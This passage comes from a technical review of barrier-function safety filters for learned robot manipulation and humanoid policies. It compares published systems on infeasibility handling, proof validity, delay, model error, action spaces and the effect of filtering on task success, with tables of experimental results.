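### When no command is safe

If the command is a joint velocity and the obstacles stand still, zero velocity is a safe command whenever no limit is already violated. It makes ḣ zero for every limit, which satisfies every barrier condition. Conflicts between the conditions arise when obstacles move, or when a new measurement shows that the arm is already too close.

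For example, suppose an object 2 cm from a link approaches it at 0.3 m/s, and a wall is 1 cm behind the link. With a gain of 5 per second, the link must retreat from the object at 0.2 m/s or more but may approach the wall at no more than 0.05 m/s, so no velocity satisfies both conditions.

With slack variables, the solver still returns an answer, but the penalty on each violation determines which limit it violates. In the example, if both violations have the same linear penalty, every retreat speed between 0.05 and 0.2 m/s has the same total penalty. The solver then picks the speed closest to the policy's command. If the policy commands zero velocity, the link retreats at 0.05 m/s, which meets the wall's limit and violates only the approaching object's. If that object is a person's hand, the designer should penalize violating its limit much more heavily than violating the wall's.

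A torque filter's constraints can conflict even in a static scene, because zero torque doesn't stop a moving arm. Several limits can require braking at the same time, and the combined torque needed may exceed what the motors can deliver. This can also happen with a single joint if its barrier gain is too high.

Published systems respond to such conflicts in very different ways:

| System | Response when the filter finds no safe command | Protection that remains |
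|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Executes the policy's original action | None |
| Park and colleagues | Stops the hand | Against static obstacles |
| Morton and Pavone | Allows violations at a penalty | Reduced, without a guarantee |
| Muraccioli and colleagues | Damps the joints or returns to the clipped policy | Torque limits at most |
| Beaudin and colleagues | Moves towards the center of the estimated free region | Usually effective, but unverified |
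| Wabersich and Zeilinger | Shortens the plan, then uses a backup controller | Full, if the model and the obstacle positions are right |
| Thumm and Althoff | Follows the last verified stopping trajectory | Full, if the person moves no faster than assumed |

Agarwal and Raghunathan's choice to run the policy's original action when their program fails is the hardest to defend. The program can fail when an updated estimate places the hazard between the gripper and the forearm, overlapping both. The original action may then push further into the hazard, whereas a program with slack would at least reduce the approach speed. They don't report how often this happened, but they name a certified fallback as future work. The two systems in the table that retain full protection both prepare their fallback in advance.

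### Whether the barrier is valid

A filter that always finds a solution in tests may still lack a valid safety proof. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) argues that the proofs in many papers on barrier functions are circular. Under the standard theorem, a robot is safe if a function h is a control barrier function, meaning that an achievable safe command exists in every state of the safe set. If researchers choose h from the geometry and never check this condition, h is what Kim calls a candidate barrier, and the guarantee reduces to saying that the robot is safe if some controller can keep it safe.

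His extreme example is a vehicle touching a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². The distance to the wall is zero, so the state is in the geometric safe set, but no command can prevent the crash.

Kim also argues that many demonstrations use robots that are too easy to keep safe. He calls a system passively safe if it stays safe when the command is zero. An arm under the model q̇ = u is passively safe around static obstacles, because it stops the moment the command does. To show how little such a test proves, he compared a barrier filter with a naive one that only requires the next predicted position to be free of collisions. With a simulated three-joint arm under this model, neither filter allowed a collision in 100 trials per setting. With a point mass that had inertia and could accelerate at up to 5 m/s², the naive filter led to collisions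 in 87% to 93% of trials. The results of the barrier filter depended on its gains, which were equal:

| Both gains | Collisions at a top speed of 1 m/s | At 2 m/s | At 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 31% | 30% |
| 4 | 17% | 68% | 60% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 74% |

The trend supports Kim's warning about gains, but the cause of the collisions is less clear. With gains of 3 and a top speed of 2 m/s, 31% of trials ended in a collision, although the reported rate of infeasible programs was zero. In continuous time, a robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the barrier condition can't collide, so something else must have contributed. Perhaps it was the 10-millisecond time steps or the way the software handled ten obstacles, but Kim doesn't separate these causes. Braking demand alone doesn't explain the results either. At 1 m/s, gains of 4 require at most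 4 m/s² of braking for a single obstacle, which is within the limit, yet 17% of trials failed.

His criticism applies to much of the evidence on arms. ATACOM, X-Safe, Hu and colleagues' AEGIS, and Morton and Pavone's velocity filter all use models without inertia, so a collision-free simulation that uses the same model doesn't show how the filter would perform at high speed. Tests on real arms or with simulated dynamics are stronger evidence, but only for the speeds and loads tested.

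A barrier can still be useful despite the equal scores on the kinematic arm. The naive filter lets a joint move at its full 2.62 rad/s until it is about 0.03 rad from its limit, but a real joint that brakes at 4 rad/s² would need 0.86 rad to stop. A barrier with a low gain slows the joint well before the limit, and the tracking theorem then gives the conditions under which the real arm stays safe. The theorem answers Kim's point only if someone has checked λ under the arm's actual torque limits, because without that check, relying on it replaces one unverified controller with another.

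Singletary and colleagues' proof shows how easily a hypothesis can go unchecked. The distance between detailed shapes is continuous, but its gradient can jump when the closest points switch. They therefore use a continuous approximation of the gradient and add a correction for its error to the barrier condition:

n · J q̇ ≥ −γh + 2 J_max v_max

Here n · J q̇ is the speed at which the arm's closest point retreats, and J_max v_max is an upper limit on that speed. Near h = 0, the condition requires a retreat at twice that limit, so no command satisfies it. With J_max = 0.7 m, a top joint speed of 0.5 rad/s and a gain of 10 per second, no command works within 3.5 cm of an obstacle. The fryer arm often has less than a few centimeters of clearance, so at such speeds the theorem would not cover the motions that matter most.

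*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2026) describes another hidden failure. Most designs rely on the relative degree being the same in every state. Where it isn't, the command can drop out of the constraint, and the filter then passes large and possibly unsafe commands without reporting a problem.

When obstacles move, stopping does not guarantee safety, because h can fall while the robot stands still. Kim tested this case with a simulated robot without inertia that had to cross a space with 20 moving obstacles, over 500 episodes per setting. The learned policy collided in 19.4% of episodes. Adding a barrier-based penalty in training reduced this to 15.6%. Filtering the original policy's commands reduced it only to 10.8%, even though the robot had the simplest dynamics. Combining the penalty and the filter gave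 9.8%, which is too close to 10.8% to show that the penalty helped a filtered robot.

### Sampling, delay and model error

Barrier proofs usually assume that the filter updates its command continuously, but real software holds each command until the next update. If a joint spends an interval T moving toward its limit at the highest permitted speed, the remaining angle shrinks from h to (1 − γT)h, where γ is the filter's gain. The joint stays within its limit as long as γT ≤ 1, so a filter running at 20 Hz can use gains of up to 20 per second.

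Delay restricts the gain γ more. If the filter uses a position that is d seconds old and the policy keeps pushing towards the limit, a joint that starts from rest overshoots the limit once γd exceeds 1/e (about 0.37). With a gain of 10 and a delay of 50 ms, a joint that starts 0.1 rad from its limit overshoots by about 0.004 rad. A small margin is enough to prevent this on a velocity-controlled joint, but torque filters need much faster updates.

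Errors in masses and friction also affect torque filters most. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and Lin, 2026) addresses these errors on a real Franka Research 3 arm running at 1,000 Hz. An observer estimates the hand's unexplained acceleration from position measurements alone, and the barrier adds a margin for the error in this estimate. The margin depends on how fast the disturbance can change, which isn't known in advance. The software therefore uses a form of conformal prediction to set this rate to a value that 90% of the changes in a window of recent measurements don't exceed.

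In a tracking test, the researchers attached a partly filled water bottle to the arm during the motion. The hand's typical position error over the whole run was about 14 mm without compensation, 9 mm with a neural network that had learned the disturbance, and 4 mm with the observer. In the safety test, the hand had to stay on one side of a virtual wall. With an ordinary barrier, the hand crossed the wall, and adding the observer reduced the violation but didn't eliminate it. With the adaptive margin, the hand stayed on the safe side and could get closer to the wall than with either of two fixed margins.

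Liu, Zhang and Lin state that the hand stays in the safe set with at least 90% probability, which is more than their derivation supports. The 90% applies only to the disturbance bound at a single time step. At 1,000 steps a second, the disturbance could exceed the bound about 100 times a second. Most of these would be harmless, because the barrier acts before the hand reaches the wall, but the derivation doesn't give the probability that the hand stays safe for a whole motion. It also assumes that the measurements in the window are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That assumption fails when the hand suddenly picks something up or hits a surface. The experiment covered only one wall and only the hand.

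For grasping, the uncertain quantities are often properties of the object. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) simulates two arms passing a box between them under an imitation-learned policy, with the box's mass and friction unknown. The software simulates the whole motion once with the most likely values and finds the moments when the grip is closest to slipping or a motor is closest to its limit. It then simulates only the next time step from those moments, with 2,304 combinations of mass and friction. It scores each result from 0 (a large margin) to 1 (failure) and passes the motion if the probability-weighted average is below a chosen tolerance. If the motion doesn't pass, the robot can make a small test motion to measure the object, or use a fallback that the designer has to supply.

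The average score can be within tolerance even when there is a serious risk. If the box slips in 10% of cases, each scoring 1, and the score is 0.2 in the rest, the average is 0.28, which would pass a tolerance of 0.3. Limiting the share of failures would be safer than limiting the average score.

### Obstacles in the wrong place

A filter in any action space protects only against the obstacles in its model. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how fast protection declines as the model becomes less accurate. When they shifted the estimated position of a static hazard, the filter kept 92% of its benefit at 25 mm and 73% at 50 mm. When the hazard moved and the estimate was not updated, the filter kept 82% at 25 mm and 28% at 50 mm. The typical error of their camera-based position estimate was 21 mm. In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model named a plausible but wrong object, and the filter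 protected the arm from that object instead.

In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or defines a silent failure as one where a system acts confidently on wrong information about the world and nothing reports an error. The review is by a company founder and reports no experiments, but it identifies a real limitation of safety filters, because a barrier condition can't detect that its input is wrong.

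If the filter ignores an obstacle's speed, the obstacle can get past the safety limit by roughly that speed divided by the barrier gain. With a gain of 10 per second, an obstacle moving at 5 cm/s can get 5 mm past the limit, which a margin can cover. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s could get 20 cm past it, or further if the arm can't retreat at 2 m/s.

Moving the filter to the torque level doesn't help with such errors. Agarwal and Raghunathan also ran Morton and Pavone's torque filter in their static scenes. The robot collided in 67% of episodes, compared with 83% without a filter and 27% with their own filter, which acts on hand commands. However, the torque filter represented the arm with spheres that stopped short of the open fingertips. In a test with a moving hazard, the torque filter's collision rate fell from 32% to 26% when the hazard was enclosed in a sphere instead of a closely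 fitted ellipsoid. The lower rate was not significantly different from the 22% with their own filter. Agarwal and Raghunathan conclude that the comparison does not show torque filtering to be less protective.

### Proved, probabilistic and measured safety

The word "guarantee" covers three kinds of claim. A proved guarantee rules out violations as long as its assumptions hold. A probabilistic one limits how often something goes wrong, and a measured result reports how often it went wrong in tests. The main systems fall into these classes as follows:

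| Class | System | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Thumm and colleagues' SARA shield | Reliable tracking of the person, a complete model of the surroundings and a known bound on the arm's tracking error |
| Proved | Clement and colleagues' plan checker | An exact model and a safe first plan |
| Proved | ATACOM | Enough motor authority and compatible limits; a bounded model error gives a bounded violation |
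| Proved | Singletary and colleagues' velocity filter | Tracking faster than the barrier gain |
| Probabilistic | X-Safe | Actions that spread evenly over the checked region |
| Probabilistic | Shen and colleagues' estimate of λ | Motions like those in the test data |
| Probabilistic | Liu, Zhang and Lin's disturbance margin | Recent disturbances that resemble the next one |
| Measured | AEGIS with camera data | The tested scenes; its proof requires perfect perception |
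| Measured | Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter | The tested scenes and hazard motions |
| Measured | Morton and Pavone's filters with slack | The simulated motions |
| Measured | LatentCBF | The tested object and policy |

Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that learned controllers in safety-critical systems need provable protection at run time. Kim likewise holds that even a million successful trials don't establish safety, because the next one could fail. Trials can't prove invariance in the mathematical sense, but a million independent trials without a failure would put the failure rate below about three in a million with 95% confidence, for conditions like those in the test. An engineer could reasonably prefer that evidence to a theorem whose assumptions nobody has checked on the arm. The 100 successful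 cases at the fryers support a much weaker claim, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

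## Choosing the policy's action space and the filter's

The designer of a filtered robot has to choose what the policy outputs and at which level the filter acts, and these choices depend on different things. A policy needs an output that a neural network can learn from limited experience and that has the same effect on the real robot as in training. A barrier filter needs no training, but its command must control the quantity it has to limit. The filter can act at the policy's level or at any level below it.

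### Early comparisons in simulation

Early studies favored policies that command the hand and leave the torques to an impedance controller, which makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. Martín-Martín and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated Franka arm to follow a path, open a door and wipe a table. Policies that output joint torques didn't even learn to follow the path. In the door task, policies that commanded the hand with enough stiffness came close to 100% success. Joint velocity policies reached 75% at best, because the arm often ran into its joint limits. The best wiping policies also chose the stiffness at each step. They pressed on the table with 28 N on average, well below the arm's payload limit of 40 N.

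Policies that commanded the hand also transferred better to another robot. When the researchers moved the policies to a simulated Sawyer arm without retraining, the joint-space policies failed, because the same joint commands move the hand differently on a different arm. The best wiping policy cleaned a real whiteboard in 8 of 10 trials. In one of the two failures, the arm moved abruptly and triggered its safety stop.

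*A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks* (Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma, 2019) measured how many simulated steps a policy needed to learn to hammer a nail, insert a peg and push a narrow block without toplling it. With both learning algorithms tested, policies learned all three tasks fastest using impedance control of the hand. With one algorithm, learning to push the block took 210,000 steps with impedance control and 590,000 with joint torques. With the other, the torque policies never learned to push it. An impedance controller gives way on contact from the start, whereas a torque policy has to learn to do so. The torque policies were usually the slowest to learn, even though the researchers had switched gravity off or compensated for it.

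### From simulation to a real arm

Tests on hardware produced a different ranking. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, trained policies in 13 action spaces to reach a target or push a box, and ran them on a real Franka arm. Six of the action spaces show the pattern:

| Policy output | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
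|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| Joint position, relative to the current one | 100% | 86% | 99% | 48% |
| Joint position, absolute | 100% | 6% | 87% | 4% |
| End-effector velocity | 100% | 43% | 99% | 73% |
| End-effector position, absolute | 99% | 25% | 100% | 57% |
| Joint torque | 100% | 64% | 40% | Not run |

End-effector velocity performed best overall in simulation, but joint velocity lost the least performance on the real arm. The torque policies for pushing were too jerky or aggressive to run safely near a table, and penalties in training and a higher control rate didn't fix this.

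Aljalbout and colleagues measured the gap between the simulator and reality by replaying the actions from the real reaching trials in simulation. The simulated joint angles differed from the real ones by 0.52 rad for torque policies and 0.03 rad for joint velocity policies. When a policy commands a velocity, a controller measures and corrects the error, whereas the motion produced by a torque command depends directly on friction and inertia, which the simulator only approximates. On hardware, every action space except torque also had a smoothing filter and a limiter on how fast commands could change, so the comparison was not entirely even.

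Even the action space that transferred best did not make the policies safe. In the pushing task, joint velocity policies violated the arm's motion limits in 66% of steps, so the software below them still had to enforce those limits.

Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, compared four outputs for policies that see through a camera on the wrist. All four succeeded in 98% to 100% of simulated attempts to pick up a block. The researchers then ran 12 picking trials and 10 pushing trials per action space on a real Franka arm. Jerk measures how rough the motion is:

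| Policy output | Picks completed | Jerk in picking (m/s³) | Distance pushed | Collisions per pushing trial | Jerk in pushing (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100% | 16.0 | 0.405 m | 8 | 14.3 |
| Joint position increment | 100% | 52.6 | 0.104 m | 0 | 24.4 |
| Pose increment | 41.67% | 26.9 | 0.050 m | 0 | 60.3 |
| Pose velocity | 0% | 24.6 | 0.000 m | 2.5 | 24.9 |

All figures except the picking success rates are medians. With only 12 trials, a 100% success rate could reflect a true rate as low as 78%, but the gap between joint and pose commands is too large to be due to chance.

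Azimi and colleagues attribute the smoothness of joint velocity commands partly to the controller's gains. A position controller's stiffness gain turns a jump in the target into a jump in torque. In their experiments, the velocity controller's damping gain was smaller than this stiffness gain for every joint.

Integrating velocity commands also smooths the motion. In picking on the real arm, the largest joint velocity command was 0.20 rad/s and the largest position increment was 0.06 rad. If the network's output flipped between its extremes at every 40-millisecond step, an ideal joint under velocity control would move back and forth by 0.008 rad, while the target under position increments would jump by 0.12 rad at each flip. However, an increment of 0.06 rad every 40 ms corresponds to 1.5 rad/s, more than seven times the highest velocity command, so part of the difference in jerk may come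 from the permitted speed. The faster commands did save time, with a median of 2.12 seconds per pick compared with 3.58 for joint velocity.

Pose commands pass through inverse kinematics, which converts any mismatch between the simulated and real arm into wrong joint targets. Near a singularity, it can also produce abrupt joint motions that a simulated motor follows better than a real one. The pose velocity version divided the remaining joint motion by the 0.04-second cycle time to get a velocity. An error of 0.01 rad in a joint target therefore changed the command by 0.25 rad/s, which may be why this version did worst.

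In pushing, the joint velocity policy moved the block farthest but often struck its edges hard. The position-based policies were gentler because the researchers had lowered the position controller's stiffness, so the arm gave way on contact. Joint velocity outputs transferred best but left contact force uncontrolled, and a filter on joint velocities can't limit that force either.

### Policies trained on demonstrations

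VLA models learn mostly from recordings of real robots, so a mismatch between simulator and hardware affects them much less. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained more than 500 imitation policies and ran them over 13,000 times on real arms. The average scores for progress on three single-arm tasks were as follows:

| Policy output | Regression policy | Flow-matching policy |
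|---|---|---|
| End-effector pose, absolute | 69.0% | 74.0% |
| End-effector pose, relative | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Joint position, absolute | 77.3% | 85.0% |
| Joint position, relative | 88.0% | 95.9% |

Relative commands improved the score by 11 to 21 percentage points. Among relative commands, hand and joint commands differed by less than 5 points, and which did better depended on the type of network. Overall, Feng and colleagues found that joint commands did better with plenty of data and training, while hand commands did better when a policy had to transfer to a new robot or task. Hand commands also did better in Martín-Martín and colleagues' simulated transfer tests. Feng and colleagues did not test torque, which they consider too inefficient to learn from demonstrations.

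Each relative target in an action chunk can be set relative to the previous target or to the robot's position at the start of the chunk. Using the starting position scored about 10% higher on average, because errors in successive steps don't add up. With ten actions in a chunk, adding up the steps can multiply the total error by up to about 6.7.

If all the targets in a chunk are defined relative to the arm's position at the start of the chunk, they don't account for corrections made by a filter below the policy. When the filter moves the arm aside at one step, the next command pulls it back towards the original path, and the filter may have to correct it again.

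### Torque policies for legged robots

The evidence for torque outputs comes mainly from walking. *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2022) trained one policy to output torques at 200 Hz and another to output joint positions at 50 Hz, which a controller converted to torques at 200 Hz. The torque policy showed potential for higher rewards and withstood large disturbances better. On a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, it walked over a grassy slope, loose pebbles and an air mattress, and recovered from a kick. The comparison is not exact because the two policies needed slightly different reward functions. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) trained a torque policy for the heavier Unitree B1 in simulation. It climbed stairs without sensing the terrain and followed speed commands without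 an estimate of the robot's speed.

Torque policies have to run fast. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) gives 1,000 Hz as an example rate for them and 50 Hz for policies that output joint positions. A small network can run at 1,000 Hz, but a VLA model that produces a chunk of actions every 400 ms would have to choose torques up to 400 ms ahead without feedback.

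Torque actions worked on legs but failed on the pushing arm. Aljalbout and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the rigid table close to the hand, where a small height error causes a hard contact. A leg is supposed to press on the ground, and walking policies can tolerate some error in how far it bends. Control rate alone doesn't explain the difference, because running the arm's torque policies above 60 Hz brought no benefit in their experiments.

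Most walking policies still output joint positions. According to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), this makes exploration easier in training. But the joints don't reach these positions. With the proportional gain of 20 Nm/rad that Chen and colleagues used, a joint supporting a 4 Nm load comes to rest 0.2 rad from its target. The policy therefore learns to choose targets that produce the right torque. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) notes that the policy's performance remains sensitive to the controller's gains. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the policy choose joint stiffness as well as position.

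A filter for such a policy has to calculate the torque that each target will produce, rather than treat the target as a position. Clipping a target to the joint's permitted range reduces the torque available near the limit, but it doesn't ensure that a fast-moving joint stops in time.

### Three filters on the same episodes

Difficulty in learning torques is no argument against filtering them, since a torque filter calculates its corrections from a dynamics model. Agarwal and Raghunathan compared filters at different levels by running three of them with the same π0.5 policy on the same simulated episodes. AEGIS and their own multi-link filter change the hand command, and OSCBF, Morton and Pavone's filter, changes the torques. Each filter ran 624 episodes in each of six conditions, one with a stationary hazard and five with a moving one. The averages were as follows:

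| Filter | Collision | Robot touched the hazard | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 53.85% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| Multi-link | 27.27% | 13.17% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

In some episodes counted as collisions, the hazard moved without the robot touching it, but counting only episodes with recorded contact doesn't change how the filters rank.

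Agarwal and Raghunathan caution that the benchmark doesn't rank the levels, because the filters modeled the robot's shape differently. The torque filter, OSCBF, seems to protect least, but its spheres left the fingertips uncovered, while the other two filters' ellipsoids enclosed the gripper with a margin. OSCBF also used its published gains, which weren't tuned for these tasks. In one condition, a bounding sphere around the hazard was enough to bring OSCBF's collision rate close to the multi-link filter's.

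The results for individual conditions also suggest that geometry was OSCBF's main problem. Its collision rate was 37 percentage points above the multi-link filter's when the hazard stood still, but only 8 points above when the hazard moved back and forth over 30 cm. Slow reactions or poor tracking would have made the gap larger when the hazard moved. AEGIS did worse with a moving hazard because it located the hazard only once. Its collision rate was close to the multi-link filter's when the hazard stood still (22.76% vs. 21.15%), but much higher when the hazard moved 15 cm (40.22% vs. 24.52%).

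A fair comparison of torque, joint and end-effector filters would give each one the same model of the robot's shape, hazard estimate and fallback for when its optimization problem has no solution. It would also need to include fast motions and force limits. The benchmark measures only whether the arm disturbs an object, so it doesn't capture a torque filter's ability to limit how hard the arm presses.

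### Filtering before and after the policy

Morton and colleagues separate the levels more cleanly in experiments on humanoids, because they enforce the same limits on the same policies in two places. Their policies follow a reference motion, such as one from a person wearing a headset, and output joint position targets 50 times a second. The kinematic filter changes the reference, and the dynamic filter changes the torques that the targets would produce.

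Besides swinging the hand down at a table, the simulated robot had to follow motions in which its arms crossed and collided. The researchers ran 100 trials per setting with each of two policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, and varied the speed from half to double the original. The share of frames in which the robot violated its limit was as follows:

| Filter | Crossed arms, TWIST2 | Crossed arms, SONIC | Swing at a table, SONIC |
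|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 37.7% | 18.9% |
| Kinematic, before the policy | 8.5% | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Dynamic, after the policy | 0.35% | 1.24% | 3.10% |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.29% |

In the swings at the table with SONIC, the deepest violation averaged 253 mm without a filter, 65 mm with the kinematic filter, 6 mm with the dynamic filter and 0.25 mm with both.

The dynamic filter can correct the policy's overshoot, but it needs an accurate model, including which feet are on the ground. This comparison favors the dynamic filter because the simulation gave it a perfect model. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also carries kinematically safe motions down to the full dynamics.

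A filtered reference usually still resembles the motions in the policy's training data, whereas a torque correction can put the robot into a state unlike those in that data. Both filters are fast enough that computing time need not determine the choice. Each ran at 1,000 Hz or more with over 300 constraints on a desktop computer, and well above 50 Hz on a small onboard computer.

Neither filter plans ahead. To pass under a bar at head height, a humanoid can crouch forward or bend backward, but bending backward makes it fall. A filter that considers only the current step can't choose between these, so a person or a planner has to.

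### Layers for a robot arm

The same division can work for an arm whose policy commands the hand. ATACOM acted below such a policy in the air hockey experiments, and Wilkinson and colleagues' filter also acts below one. For a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base, Morton and colleagues suggest letting a VLA model command the hands and enforcing the barriers in the model-based controller below it.

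When an arm has two filters, the upper one should usually be more cautious, so that it handles ordinary corrections and the lower one acts only when the arm fails to follow them. If a joint is 0.1 rad from its stop, a velocity filter with a gain of 5 per second limits it to 0.5 rad/s. At that speed, the joint must slow down at 2.5 rad/s² to stay under the limit as it approaches the stop. A torque filter with both gains at 10 would let the joint keep its speed at this point, so it doesn't intervene as long as the joint follows the velocity command. If a push or a tracking error makes the joint move too fast, the torque filter brakes it.

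A well-placed filter can still work badly with a policy that has no information about the filter's corrections. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a real Unitree G1 reach towards a basketball with a torque-level filter active. With a version of TWIST2 trained without the filter, the robot thrashed so violently that operators had to stop 5 of 10 trials. After the policy was fine-tuned with the filter active, the robot completed all 10.

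## What filtering does to task performance

The Unitree G1 thrashed when its policy ran with a filter that had not been used in training, but other policies have worked well with filters added afterwards. AEGIS even raised average task success on SafeLIBERO, though it lowered it on VLA-Arena, another simulated benchmark. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AEGIS reduced π0.5's average success from 66.0% to 49.1% on ten VLA-Arena tasks with stationary obstacles. A likely reason is that a collision on SafeLIBERO often ruins the task, so preventing it helps. In VLA-Arena, the target can lie among objects that the arm must not disturb, and the unfiltered policy often succeeds despite touching them.

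Researchers disagree about whether to change the filter or the policy. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a filter can protect an already trained policy without hurting task performance if it keeps the robot on the policy's intended path. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this doesn't help when an obstacle blocks the path, and uses more varied demonstrations to prepare the policy for corrections. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues for enforcing the limits during training as well as at run time.

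### How corrections derail a task

A barrier filter picks the safe command nearest to the policy's, even if that command makes no progress on the task. Suppose the hand moves straight towards a post at 0.2 m/s and the filter has a gain of 10 per second. The filter starts to slow the hand when the gap is 2 cm. Half a second later, the gap is about 0.1 mm and the speed about 1 mm/s. The policy's command has no sideways component for the filter to keep, so the hand stays in deadlock in front of the post for as long as the policy repeats the command.

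The arm can also keep moving without completing its task. In one VLA-Arena episode, it had to pick up an onion surrounded by bottles. AEGIS corrected its motion continuously from step 40 to step 88. These corrections moved the gripper away from both the bottles and the onion, and the episode timed out at step 309.

Chattering occurs when the policy repeatedly commands motion past a limit and the filter repeatedly overrides it, so the command oscillates. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measures this by how much the command changes from one time step to the next. If a policy moves a joint towards its stop at 1 rad/s and a fallback moves it away at the same speed, switching between them every 50 ms changes the command by 2 rad/s each time. X-Safe's livelock near the cylinder was a slower version of the same conflict.

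A policy that outputs actions in chunks can't respond to a correction until it produces the next chunk. Suppose the filter moves the hand 3 cm sideways to avoid an obstacle during the third of ten actions. If each action is a displacement from the previous position, the remaining seven follow a path 3 cm to the side, and the gripper may miss the cup. If the actions are absolute positions or targets set relative to the start of the chunk, they move the hand back towards the obstacle.

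Imitation learning makes a policy reliable in states that resemble its demonstrations, but a filter can push the robot into states that no demonstrator visited. This distribution shift makes the policy's next action less reliable, even if the policy receives a new image after every action. Less reliable actions can lead to further corrections, which can take the robot even farther from the demonstrated states.

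### Slowing down along the path

Römer and colleagues' method, PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), avoids unfamiliar positions by changing only the arm's speed. It adds up the joint displacements in a chunk to get waypoints, then computes the fastest trajectory through them that respects limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter makes the same kind of check as SARA shield, and if the check fails, the arm brakes along its planned path. The policy's inputs are camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so a slow arm doesn't look unusual to the policy.

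The researchers tested PACS on a Franka arm with 30 runs per setting. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks into a box while a person picked up green ones, and no contact was allowed. The other tasks allowed contact below an energy limit.

| Task | Policy | Success without a filter | Success with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting next to a person | Diffusion policy | 77% | 80% |
| Taking a block from a hand | Diffusion policy | 100% | 97% |
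| Taking a block from a hand | SmolVLA | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding with a fork | Diffusion policy | 63% | 63% |

Every unfiltered run violated a safety limit, and no run with PACS did. On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier filter, which moved the arm away from the person. Only 43% of those runs succeeded, because the arm often reached positions from which the policy couldn't recover. The feeding results come from tests on a printed face with a cut-out mouth, although the researchers also fed a real person in a demonstration.

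Slowing down preserves the path only if the software reproduces the motion of every joint. In the simulated tests by Römer and colleagues, the policy commanded the hand, so PACS first had to convert its outputs into joint motions. With a controller that followed the hand commands directly, the unfiltered policy succeeded 91% of the time across three manipulation tasks. With the conversion but no braking, it succeeded 70% of the time, and with braking 69% or 72%, depending on the contact rule. In the task of fitting a nut over a peg, success was 74% with the direct controller and 34% with the conversion but no braking. Römer and colleagues attribute the lower success to small conversion errors, but the two versions also executed a different number of actions before replanning.

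A filter could instead slow down a sequence of hand poses, which keeps the hand on its path but not necessarily the elbow.

With torque commands, simply scaling down the policy's output doesn't work. If the arm follows the same path at a fraction s of the original speed, its velocities shrink by s and its accelerations by s². Ignoring friction, the equation of motion then gives

τ_slow = s²(M q̈ + c) + g

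where q̈ and c belong to the original motion. The gravity term g doesn't shrink. Suppose a joint needs 10 Nm to hold up the arm and 4 Nm to accelerate it. At half speed it needs 10 + 1 = 11 Nm, whereas halving the command would give 7 Nm and let the arm sink. The filter therefore needs a dynamics model to slow a torque policy along its path.

Braking also can't get the arm past an obstacle that stays where it is, such as a milk carton in front of a bowl, whereas a person usually moves out of the way. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work.

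### Steering around the obstacle

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can guide the robot's hand around an obstacle. The software adds up the hand displacements in an action chunk and checks whether the predicted path enters an enlarged ellipsoid around the obstacle. If it does, the software generates one route to the left and one to the right, each with three waypoints, for entering the detour, leaving it and rejoining the policy's path. A score rewards clearance and progress and penalizes long detours and large deviations.

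The filter then solves

minimize ‖u − u_nom‖² + λ‖u_xyz − u_route‖² subject to ḣ ≥ −αh

where u_xyz is the translational part of the command, u_route points towards the next waypoint, and α is the barrier gain. The first term may also weight the parts of the command differently. The route is only a soft goal, so it can't override the barrier. For the hand stuck in front of the post, a route that pulls sideways at 0.1 m/s would produce a sideways motion of 0.05 m/s if both terms had equal weight. That would end the deadlock.

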